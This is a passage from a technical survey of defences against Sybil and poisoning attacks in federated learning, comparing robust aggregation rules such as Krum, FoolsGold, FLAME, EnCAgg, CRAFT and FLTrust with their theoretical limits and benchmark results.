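| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Plain averaging outperformed all three robust rules under the mimic attack. Sybils normally cannot see an honest client's update, but an adversary might achieve a similar effect by training one Sybil on a narrow set of genuine data and having the others copy its update.

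As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which randomly sorts the updates into small buckets, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. The averages differ less than the original updates do, which makes honest clients easier to recognise. But a single Sybil can corrupt its whole bucket, so if four of 20 clients are Sybils and each bucket holds two updates, the corrupted share of the rule's inputs can rise from 20% to 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) notes that an unlucky sorting may not reduce the differences at all, and proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead.

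No aggregation rule can eliminate this error entirely, because an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data. Suppose nine clients send 0 and one sends 5. The correct average is 0.5 if the unusual client is honest and 0 if it is malicious. Whatever the server outputs will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of these cases.

The same reasoning shows how the error depends on heterogeneity. If a share $\delta$ of clients sends $a$ and the rest send 0, the correct average is $\delta a$ if the unusual clients are honest and 0 if they are malicious. They can plausibly be honest only if the variance of all the updates, $\delta(1-\delta)a^2$, is at most $\zeta^2$, the largest variance allowed among honest updates. When $\delta$ is small, $a$ can therefore be as large as about $\zeta/\sqrt{\delta}$, which makes the unavoidable squared error about $(\delta a/2)^2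 = \delta\zeta^2/4$.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for training as a whole. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the honest clients' average loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and $\hat w$ the final model. In the worst case,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat w)\rVert^2 \ \ge\ \Omega(\delta\zeta^2)
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\hat w)-\mathcal{L}^*\bigr] \ \ge\ \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right),$$

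where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest achievable loss, $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of". More rounds of training cannot reduce the error below this level.

The bound has an exception when one model can fit every honest client's data. In that case, the honest clients' gradients all shrink to zero as training approaches that model, so these clients increasingly agree and an attacker becomes easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks usually come close to this situation, and they prove that training can then reach the optimum if the share of malicious clients is small enough.

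Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, combine both situations in a single measure of disagreement. If $H$ is the set of honest clients and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is client $i$'s loss, they assume that for every model $w$,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(w)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)\rVert^2 \ \le\ G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)\rVert^2 .$$

$G$ limits the disagreement that remains at the best model, and $B$ limits how fast it grows further away. They prove that an algorithm can guarantee a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum only if

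$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\varepsilon \ \ge\ \frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(n-2f-B^2 f\bigr)} .$$

The breakdown point is one half only when $B=0$. Rearranging the first condition shows that an adversary facing $h$ honest clients needs $h/(1+B^2)$ Sybils to remove the guarantee:

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Sybils needed against 10 honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 |
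| 1 | 33% | 5 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 |
| 4 | 17% | 2 |

The error also grows well before the breakdown point. If 10% of clients are malicious, increasing $B^2$ from 0 to 7 makes the minimum error eight times as large.

The proof shows why the attackers don't need a majority. It divides the clients into two groups of $f$, which favor different models, and a middle group of $n-2f$, for which both models work almost equally well. Either of the two opposing groups could be the malicious one. The middle group is honest, but its data contain little information about the parameters on which the models differ, so it barely helps to decide between them. The digit experiment by Fung and colleagues had a similar structure, since nine of the ten honest clients had no examples of the targeted digit.

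These are worst-case results, so an attack above the breakdown point will not necessarily succeed. But Allouah and colleagues observed a similar limit in practice. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit, and one to nine attackers that reversed the sign of their updates. They tested the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing. All four rules failed once there were four attackers, which is more than a quarter of the clients.

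An operator cannot easily calculate the breakdown point of a real federation. $G$ and $B$ describe only the honest clients, which the server cannot identify, and they must hold for every possible model. Allouah and colleagues could only approximate them, even in their own simulation.

### How the rules compare in tests

Most defences were first tested by the people who proposed them, against attacks they chose. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under the same conditions. The models were trained on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with similar and different data across clients, and with one or several local training steps per round, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table shows averages across the attacks. Higher values are better in the two accuracy columns and worse in the other two.

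| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, digits | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, photos | Success of targeted attacks, digits | Success of targeted attacks, photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
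| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photographs. On digits, Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean protected accuracy less well than plain averaging. Yet Krum and Multi-Krum were among the best defences against targeted attacks, most of which were backdoors. Norm bounding protected accuracy but hardly reduced the success of targeted attacks. An operator would therefore choose a rule based on the kind of attack it feared.

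Differences between clients' data mattered at least as much as the choice of rule. In tests on digits with one local step per round, accuracy under untargeted attacks was lower when clients' data differed than when it was similar. It fell from 91.9% to 52.3% with the median, from 70.4% to 45.5% with Krum, and from 72.6% to 39.8% with the trimmed mean. Zhang and colleagues concluded that almost no robust defence exists for heterogeneous data.

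Their results also show that a defence that does well in early tests can do poorly under other conditions. Karimireddy and colleagues found that bucketing improved almost every rule they tried, in tests where usually 20% of clients were malicious. In the benchmark, bucketing combined with Krum had the lowest accuracy of all the defences under untargeted attacks on both datasets. One likely reason is that bucketing can multiply the attackers' share of the inputs beyond what Krum tolerates. Karimireddy and colleagues also strongly recommended centred clipping, a form of norm bounding that limits each update's distance from the previous round's result. In the benchmark, it beat plain averaging by less than five points on each dataset.

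The benchmark is limited because all clients took part in every round, both datasets are small, and some defences did not run properly on photographs with the chosen settings. Its averages also weight every attack equally, although a real adversary would choose the attack that works best against the rule in use.

Tests from 2026 confirm that how well these rules work depends on the attack. *PoCQ* (2026) tested 20 clients, four of them malicious, in a system without a central server. Krum averaged only 45.97% accuracy on heterogeneous data, which *PoCQ* attributes to the rule's reliance on a single client. Plain averaging was the most accurate method under two attacks designed to resemble honest updates, because the four attackers did less damage than sometimes rejecting honest clients did. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026)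 found that the accuracy of plain averaging collapsed under several attacks but was competitive under one that stayed close to the honest updates.

Both of these studies introduce a defence that does better overall than the standard rules in their tests. *XFED* introduces an attack that, with 20% of clients malicious, overcame every defence tested except FLTrust, which relies on a small clean dataset held by the server. All three findings may be correct, but in each case the researchers chose the conditions for testing their own method.

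Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences and concluded that flaws in their experiments create a false sense of security. Experimental flaws can also exaggerate the threat. *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, found that bugs in the published code of several attacks had inflated their reported success. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) notes that about 40% of earlier studies trained with a single local step per round, which converges more slowly than federated averaging. Zhang and colleagues found that untargeted attacks do more damage under single-step training, so those studies may overstate the risk to systems that use several local steps.

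Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of attackers, using 5, 10 and 24 out of 50 clients. Krum's accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35% between 5 and 24 attackers, while FLTrust and DnC lost only about 1%. DnC removes the updates that lie furthest along their main direction of variation. It needs no trusted data, but the server must know the number of malicious clients or a reliable upper limit on it, as *Compression Footprints* notes, and a federation with open registration has no such limit.

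## Comparing clients' updates with one another

A server that can recognise fake clients by their updates does not need to estimate how many clients are malicious. FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for updates that are too similar. Sybils that share a goal should send more similar updates than honest clients, which train on different data. The server therefore reduces the weight of any client whose updates closely match another client's. Extra Sybils bring the adversary little benefit, because each one is another close match.

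Unlike FoolsGold, which treats similar updates as suspicious, most later defences treat the largest group of similar updates as honest and discard the rest. FoolsGold may penalise honest clients that have similar data, while these clustering defences may discard honest clients that have rare data.

### How FoolsGold works

In each round, the server calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for every client. It starts by adding up all the updates that the client has sent so far. If $g_{i,t}$ is client $i$'s update in round $t$, its history after $T$ rounds is

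$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{i,t}.$$

Each update depends on which training examples the client happened to use, so two Sybils with the same goal may send quite different updates in a single round. When each client's updates are summed over several rounds, these random differences partly cancel out, while the component in the Sybils' shared direction grows.

The server then compares every pair of histories by their cosine similarity,

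$$c_{ij} = \frac{H_i\cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two clients' update histories is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so a Sybil cannot make itself look different by enlarging its updates.

The comparison covers only the model's last layer, whose parameters directly affect its predictions. Within that layer, the server can give more weight to the largest parameters or ignore the smallest ones. This feature weighting makes it harder for Sybils to hide their similarity by changing parameters that barely affect the predictions.

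An honest client may still resemble a Sybil, especially if it has genuine examples of the class under attack. The next step, pardoning, is meant to protect such clients. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client. If $v_j > v_i$, client $j$ has a closer match and is more likely to be a Sybil, so the server multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$ when it calculates client $i$'s weight. For example, if an honest client's highest similarity is 0.5, to a Sybil, and that Sybil has a similarity of 0.99 to another Sybil, pardoning reduces the honest client's score from 0.5 to about 0.25.

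The server subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 to get a provisional weight $\alpha_i$. It then divides all these weights by the largest one, so at least one client keeps its full weight. The last step applies a logit function, which pushes the weights towards 0 or 1:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right).$$

The server replaces negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1. The operator chooses the confidence parameter $\kappa$. If $\kappa = 1$, rescaled weights below about 0.38 become 0 and those above about 0.62 become 1.

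Without the logit step, a large enough group of Sybils could still poison the model. If 990 Sybils had a similarity of 0.99, each would keep a weight of about 0.01. Their total weight would be about 9.9, almost as much as that of ten honest clients with full weight.

### When the premise holds and when it is reversed

Two small examples, both with $\kappa = 1$ and no feature weighting, show how much depends on the premise. In the first, two Sybils have a similarity of 0.99 to each other, and one honest client has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. In the second, two honest clients have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, two Sybils have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and each honest client has a similarity of 0 to each Sybil.

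| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Provisional weight | Rescaled | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example: each Sybil | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| First example: honest client | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Second example: each honest client | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Second example: each Sybil | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

FoolsGold works perfectly in the first example. In the second, the two honest clients are more similar to each other than the Sybils are, so the server penalises the honest clients instead. The Sybils get 91% of the total weight, compared with 50% under plain averaging. If the honest clients' similarity were above about 0.81, they would get no weight.

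### The original evaluation

Fung and colleagues compared FoolsGold with other rules by repeating their experiment with one digit per honest client, this time with up to nine Sybils that labelled 1s as 7s. They also tested a backdoor that made the model classify any image with a white pixel in the bottom-right corner as a 7. They gave Multi-Krum the exact number of Sybils, which a real server would not know.

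Multi-Krum did especially poorly because it removed honest clients, whose updates differed from one another more than the Sybils' did. The median and the trimmed mean also failed as the number of Sybils grew. FoolsGold still prevented both attacks when there were nine Sybils.

In a more extreme test, FoolsGold stopped the same attack when 990 Sybils carried it out against ten honest clients. The argument that no rule can work once half the clients are Sybils applies when the two groups of updates have the same spread. But here the Sybils' updates were much closer together, which gave FoolsGold the extra information it needs.

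The researchers also tested FoolsGold on photographs of faces, records of network intrusions and product reviews. It stopped most attacks, including simultaneous attacks by different groups of Sybils, and kept the models accurate. Most of these tests used neither the update history nor the feature weighting, which the researchers examined separately.

The method also worked when the honest clients' data overlapped. In tests with five Sybils and ten honest clients, the attack succeeded on at most about 1% of the targeted images, even when every honest client had a random sample of all the classes. The clients computed each update from a small batch, usually 50 digits or 8 faces, so honest updates still differed by chance. Clients that train for longer between updates would average out more of this random variation, so the result may not apply to them.

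To find out which parts of the algorithm mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

- Without the history, five Sybils that used very small batches were able to poison the model.
- Without pardoning, the attack on the intrusion records still failed, but the model made more errors, particularly on the targeted classes. This suggests that the server was penalising honest clients.
- Without the logit step, the 990 Sybils succeeded.

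Pardoning did not prevent every false positive. In one test on the intrusion records, the server penalised an honest client that happened to resemble a single attacker, and the model became less accurate.

A lone attacker is harder to catch by comparing updates because no other attacker sends similar ones. When Fung and colleagues combined an attack by five Sybils with one by a single client, FoolsGold missed the single client and Multi-Krum missed the Sybils. Using both defences together stopped both attacks.

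The FoolsGold paper recommends the defence only against targeted poisoning by Sybils that use the same data and remain in the federation. It acknowledges that enough Sybils can evade the defence if they coordinate and adapt to it. FoolsGold cannot be used with secure aggregation because the server must see every client's update. Each class must also appear in at least one honest client's data.

### Later tests of FoolsGold

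Ghafourian, Fierrez and colleagues (2023) got more mixed results in *SaFL*, where they tested FoolsGold with ten honest clients, each holding photographs of one person. The attack failed completely with up to four Sybils, but the training loss (the model's error on its training data) rose to about 3.8, compared with about 1 in an undefended system without Sybils. When the Sybils had different targets, the loss rose to about 6.

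These figures suggest that FoolsGold prevented the attack but made the model much worse, although training loss may overstate the decline. If the loss includes the Sybils' mislabelled photographs, a model that correctly ignores the false labels will also have a higher loss.

Ghafourian and colleagues proposed using the median update from each group of similar clients instead of penalising them all. Four similar Sybils then count as one client. One setting limited the attack's success to about 30%, and another kept the training loss close to normal, but they did not find a setting that clearly did both. This is understandable when only one honest client has photographs of the targeted person, because the Sybils together still have as much influence as that client.

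FoolsGold's performance also varies with the type of attack. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) tested it on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 20 clients, four of them malicious. All clients had similar data, and the attackers poisoned half of theirs. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, so lower values are better. It includes AlignIns, the defence the paper introduces.

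| Defence | Fixed trigger | Trigger split among attackers | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 67.6% | 70.4% | 79.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 97.5% | 4.3% | 89.2% |
| FoolsGold | 68.8% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| AlignIns | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The Neurotoxin attack plants a backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. FoolsGold almost eliminated this attack but gave little or no protection against the other two.

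In another test, the server randomly chose 20 of 100 clients in each round. The backdoor worked 99.99% of the time despite FoolsGold, whether the clients' data were similar or different. Random selection gives the server a shorter history for each client, which may have contributed to the failure. Sybils that rejoin have no history. FoolsGold also failed in Tertulino and colleagues' simulation of hospitals.

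### Trusting the largest group

A clustering defence sorts similar updates into groups and decides which groups to trust. Some early methods always formed two groups and discarded the smaller one. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) points out two problems with this. If a round has no attackers, the server still discards honest updates. And if attackers plant several different backdoors at once, some malicious updates may end up in the same group as the honest ones.

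FLAME groups clients' models without fixing the number of groups in advance. The server measures the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of models. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then looks for a dense group that contains more than half of the clients, and the server discards every model outside it.

An attacker can evade clustering by keeping a malicious model close to the honest ones. FLAME's server therefore also limits each remaining update to the median length of all the updates, averages them, and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that is left. In tests on image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection, Nguyen and colleagues found that this removed backdoors with a negligible loss of accuracy. Their proof that the noise is sufficient covers only linear models, and they relied on experiments for neural networks.

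These methods assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. If 11 Sybils with similar updates join 10 honest clients, they can form the required majority by themselves, and the server may discard every honest update.

AlignIns uses two other signals. The first is the cosine similarity between a client's update and the current shared model. Xu and colleagues expect malicious clients' updates to point in an unusual direction because those clients have to teach the model both its normal task and the backdoor.

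The second signal is the sign of each parameter change. For each parameter, the server determines whether most clients want to increase or decrease it. It then takes the largest 30% of the changes in a client's update and calculates the share that agree with the majority. If $K_i$ is the set of those $k$ parameters and $p_j$ is the majority's sign for parameter $j$, the score is

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\bigl|\{\,j\in K_i : \operatorname{sign}(g_i[j]) = p_j\,\}\bigr|.$$

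Restricting the comparison to the largest changes keeps the many unimportant parameters from hiding a backdoor.

In the standard setting, the server discards the update of any client that is more than one standard deviation from the median on either signal. It then limits the length of the remaining updates and averages them. If both signals were independent and normally distributed, the server would discard about 53% of honest clients' updates even without an attack. In tests where clients had similar data, this reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 89.5% for plain averaging. Discarding so many updates could do more harm if some of them came from clients with data that no other client had.

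Xu and colleagues' guarantee holds only if fewer than about a third of clients are malicious. In most of their tests, 20% of clients were malicious, and in some, 30% were. In the test with 100 clients, the backdoor worked 0.9% of the time when clients had similar data and 1.9% when their data differed.

The limit on length was essential. Without it, the backdoor worked 47% of the time in a test with 20 clients that had different data, even though the server used both signals. The filter alone had evidently let some malicious updates through. Restoring the limit reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1.7%.

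### Starting from clients known to be honest

A server can avoid relying on a majority if it already knows that a few clients are honest. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) uses this idea to choose which group of updates to trust. It requires at least two known honest clients but assumes no limit on the share of malicious ones.

The server reduces each update to a point on a plane, using the two directions in which the updates differ most. It then groups points that lie close together. It uses the distance between the points of two of the known honest clients to decide what counts as close. It trusts the group that contains these two points or, if they fall outside every group, the group nearest to them.

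Honest updates can be so scattered that they do not belong to any group. To recover some of them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the trusted group. These points can connect isolated honest updates to that group. The server then groups the points again, removes the artificial ones and averages the original updates of the clients that remain.

Experiments on EnCAgg used 20 clients for images and 50 for news recommendations. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed to keep malicious updates close to honest ones. FLGuardian, another clustering defence, treats the larger group as honest.

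| Defence | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 43.3% | 15.6% |
| Median | 32.6% | 17.2% |
| Krum | 71.4% | 17.1% |
| FLGuardian | 80.1% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 80.6% | 80.4% |

FLGuardian did almost as well as EnCAgg when attackers were a small minority, but it failed once they were a majority. On news recommendations, EnCAgg's ranking score fell only from 65.3 to 62.3 as the share of malicious clients rose from 5% to 80%. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model ranks an article the user clicked above one they did not, so guessing would give 50. Malicious clients could behave honestly in any round, so these percentages are upper limits on the share of updates that were poisoned.

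EnCAgg also held up against an attack tailored to it. With 60% of clients malicious, accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 73.1% for plain averaging.

The results show how useful a few trusted identities can be, but the tests do not compare EnCAgg with simply averaging the known honest clients' updates and ignoring everyone else's. This comparison is important because no Sybil could affect that average. EnCAgg's advantage should be greatest when the known clients have little data or unrepresentative data.

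EnCAgg also requires some clients that are known to be honest. A hospital consortium could use its founding members, and a phone company could use devices it runs itself. A service with open registration and no clients known to be honest cannot use EnCAgg.

### Traces left by compression

A different approach compares how compression changes clients' updates. Clients often compress their updates before sending them, and some compression methods discard detail within a set margin of error. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (September 2026) introduces CRAFT, a defence that uses this loss of detail to look for malicious updates.

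After receiving the updates, the server rescales them, compresses them again and restores them. It then records five numbers for each client:

- the size of the error relative to the update
- the cosine similarity between the update before and after compression
- the mean squared error
- the change in the share of values close to zero
- how much smaller the compressed file is

These numbers form the update's compression footprint. The server calculates them itself because a malicious client could report false ones. An attack may keep an update at a normal distance from the others but still change the pattern of its values, which may alter the footprint.

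CRAFT assumes that a majority of clients are honest, but the server does not need to know how many are malicious. It looks for the smallest region that is centred on one client's footprint and contains more than half of all the footprints. If $d_i$ is client $i$'s distance from the centre, divided by the region's radius, the client's weight is

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1+(2d_i)^4}.$$

A client at the centre has a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge has 0.5, and one at the edge has about 0.06. The server then takes a weighted median of each parameter.

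The tests used 25 clients with similar data, nine of them malicious, and covered three datasets and six attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. CRAFT was the most accurate of seven methods in 7 of the 18 cases and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. DnC, which must be given an upper limit on the number of attackers, was slightly more accurate than CRAFT in all six tests on shopping records.

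The footprints become less informative as the attackers approach half of the clients. In one test on CIFAR-10, malicious clients had only 0.03% of the total weight when they made up 32% of the federation, and still only 1.4% when they made up 44%. Once the Sybils exceed half of the clients, they can form the majority region themselves.

Differences between clients' data also weaken the signal. Under one attack, increasing those differences raised the attackers' weight from 0.28% to 1.21%. The researchers place strongly differing data outside CRAFT's main scope, and they did not design the method to stop backdoors.

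### Honest clients that look suspicious

The weight given to attackers is only one measure of a defence, because a server can keep that weight low and still exclude honest clients with valuable data.

In a hypothetical federation of ten honest hospitals, seven are general hospitals with similar patients, and the other three specialise in children, cancer and burns. The general hospitals' updates have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the specialists' updates have no similarity to any others.

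FLAME needs a group of at least six, so the seven general hospitals would probably form it, and the server would discard the three specialists. If this happened in every round, the model would learn nothing from the children's hospital. FoolsGold, with $\kappa = 1$ and no feature weighting, would instead keep the specialists at full weight and exclude the general hospitals, because the logit step turns each general hospital's rescaled weight of 0.2 into 0. Pardoning would not help, because the general hospitals all have the same highest similarity.

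Longer histories can make FoolsGold's mistake more likely. Suppose two honest clients have similar data, and each of their updates consists of the same vector $m$ plus independent random variation with total variance $\sigma^2$. After $T$ rounds, the similarity between their histories is roughly

$$\frac{T\lVert m\rVert^2}{T\lVert m\rVert^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If the summed updates of two honest clients have a similarity of 0.1 after one round, the similarity rises to 0.53 after ten rounds and 0.85 after 50. Adding up the updates therefore reveals what honest clients have in common in the same way that it reveals Sybils. Real updates change direction during training, so the similarity may rise more slowly, but random variation may still not be enough to keep honest clients' sums dissimilar.

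EnCAgg reduces the risk for hospitals with rare data only if the known honest clients are varied enough. A children's hospital might stay in the trusted group if the known clients include another children's hospital. If they are all general hospitals, its update may be too far from theirs for even the artificial points to connect them. In a test on news recommendations with 10% malicious clients, removing the artificial points reduced overall performance by only about 0.1 points.

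Combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, as Fung and colleagues did, would stop more kinds of attack, but it could also penalise honest clients whose updates are too similar to or too different from the others. A test of overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. For example, if children make up 2% of the test patients, a model that misdiagnoses every child loses at most two percentage points of accuracy.

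## Checking updates against trusted data and past behaviour

A server can judge clients without comparing them with one another if it has other evidence of what a good update looks like. It may hold a small clean dataset, ask clients to test each other's updates, or compare each client with its own past behaviour. Sybils cannot tamper with a dataset that never leaves the server, but they can report false test results and escape a bad record by registering again.

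### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed that the server train alongside the clients. It collects a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and uses it in every round to compute its own update, $g_0$. It then scores each client's update $g_i$ by its cosine similarity to $g_0$ and replaces negative scores with 0:

$$s_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right).$$

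Finally, the server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, using the scores as weights:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

An update that points more than 90 degrees away from the server's gets no weight, and an attacker gains nothing by enlarging an update.

FLTrust can tolerate a malicious majority because a client's score does not depend on how many other clients agree with it. The updates that receive any weight all point at least slightly in the direction of the server's own update, and so does their average. Sybils therefore cannot make the model move directly against the server's update, however many there are.

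They can still push it sideways. Suppose the server's update is (1, 0), one honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), and each Sybil sends (0.1, 0.995). All these vectors have length 1, so the honest client scores 0.8 and each Sybil scores 0.1. With twenty Sybils, the result is

$$\frac{0.8\,(0.8,\ 0.6) + 20\times 0.1\,(0.1,\ 0.995)}{0.8 + 20\times 0.1} \approx (0.30,\ 0.88).$$

| Sybils | Their share under plain averaging | Their share under FLTrust | FLTrust's result |
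|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | (0.80, 0.60) |
| 1 | 50% | 11% | (0.72, 0.64) |
| 8 | 89% | 50% | (0.45, 0.80) |
| 20 | 95% | 71% | (0.30, 0.88) |
| 100 | 99% | 93% | (0.15, 0.97) |

FLTrust reduces each Sybil's influence but does not limit their combined influence. If an honest client scores 0.8 and each Sybil scores 0.1, eight Sybils can balance the honest client. If the honest client's data differed more from the root dataset and it scored only 0.2, two Sybils would be enough. The server could ignore all scores below some minimum, but this would also exclude honest clients with unusual data.

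Sybils can also get high scores. In an update with a score of 0.9, the component perpendicular to the server's update can still be 0.44 times the update's full length. If the root dataset contains no examples of a backdoor's trigger, the server's update gives little information about the parameters the backdoor uses. A Sybil could therefore train mostly on genuine data and hide the backdoor in the perpendicular component.

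Cao and colleagues proved a bound on the damage that holds for any number of malicious clients. If $w^*$ is the best model and $\alpha$ the learning rate, then with high probability the model after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert \le (1-\rho)^t\,\lVert w_0 - w^*\rVert + \frac{12\,\alpha\,\Delta_1}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ depends on the shape of the loss, the learning rate and the root dataset. The first term shrinks during training if $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, but the second remains. $\Delta_1$ grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ the number of root examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, it is about 190 times $\sigma_1$, a measure of how much gradients vary between examples. The bound is therefore very loose for large models. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that clients take one training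 step per round, and that the root data and all clients' data come from the same distribution.

### How well FLTrust works in tests

The experiments give stronger support than the proof does. Cao and colleagues tested six datasets, usually with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 100 root examples. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and its last column shows how often a backdoor worked. The researchers gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of attackers.

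| Rule | No attack | Attack designed against the median and trimmed mean | Attack designed against FLTrust | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84% | 19% | 10% | 100% |
| Krum | 46% | 49% | 42% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 76% | 28% | 31% | 96% |
| Median | 75% | 25% | 18% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 82% | 80% | 80% | 2% |

On handwritten digits, FLTrust withstood existing attacks even when 90% of clients were malicious. Against an attack designed to defeat it, FLTrust kept accuracy close to normal until roughly 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. In that attack, the adversary knew every honest client's update and the server's own, which Sybils normally would not. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

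A server's clean root dataset is more useful for judging clients' updates than for replacing them. Training on that dataset alone would avoid Sybils altogether, but 100 examples are too few to train a good model. In the test on digits, training on them alone gave 79% accuracy, compared with 95% for FLTrust.

An operator may already have suitable data if it trained the first version of the model centrally. *Federated Art Chase* (October 2026) tested this with a sketch classifier, using 1,000 drawings from the original training set as root data. Ten clients then adjusted the model's last layer. With three malicious clients, a backdoor worked 21.9% of the time under plain averaging and 1.8% under FLTrust. With five, the figures were 31.3% and 4.0%. FLTrust gave no protection when all ten clients were malicious. This is consistent with the proof, which limits the model's distance from the best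 one but does not rule out a backdoor.

### Clean data may be missing or unrepresentative

Cao and colleagues think most operators can afford to collect 100 clean examples. They report that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset, and suggest that a company could hire people to label digits. But an operator that coordinates hospitals may have no patient records, and any that one hospital donated would reflect only that hospital's patients. Similarly, employees' typing would cover few of the languages and subjects that a phone keyboard has to handle.

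To measure the effect of unrepresentative data, the researchers drew a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, where an even mix would have 10% from each class:

| Share from one class | No attack | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 80% |
| 20% | 82% | 80% |
| 40% | 82% | 73% |
| 60% | 79% | 32% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |

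FLTrust tolerated moderate bias, but at 60% bias the model lost most of its accuracy under attack, even though it looked normal without one. An operator that tested the system only with honest clients might not notice the problem.

Biased root data can also exclude honest clients. If the data come from general hospitals, a children's hospital may receive a low score or none. If an insider poisons the root dataset, or the operator collects it from an untrustworthy website, the server may favour the attackers.

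*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes SafeFL, which generates a dataset during training so that the operator doesn't have to collect one. However, the server then has to rely on generated data to represent the data honest clients hold.

### Asking other clients to test updates

A server can use clients as testers because they have plenty of real data. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method in which the server randomly sorts updates into groups, averages each group into a trial model, and sends each trial model to several clients that did not contribute to it. For each class of data, a tester reports only whether the model performs acceptably, because a malicious tester could otherwise report an arbitrarily high score for a poisoned model.

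If $r$ of a group's $e$ testers complain, with $r$ at least 1, the server multiplies the group's weight by

$$\max\left(0,\ v\left[1-\frac{4(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right]\right).$$

Zhao and colleagues recommend $v=0.5$. With three testers, this means one complaint halves a group's weight and two reduce it to zero. In a test with ten groups, one of them poisoned, halving the poisoned group's weight reduced the attack's success rate to about 15%. Cutting the weight by only a quarter did not stop the attack.

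The method fails if Sybils do the testing. *Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning* points out that client-side detection depends on truthful reports. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a poisoned group has only a 0.03% chance of escaping because all three of its testers are malicious. They assume that the server picks the three testers at random from a large federation. But the probability rises quickly with the number of Sybils, and false complaints against honest groups are much easier to arrange.

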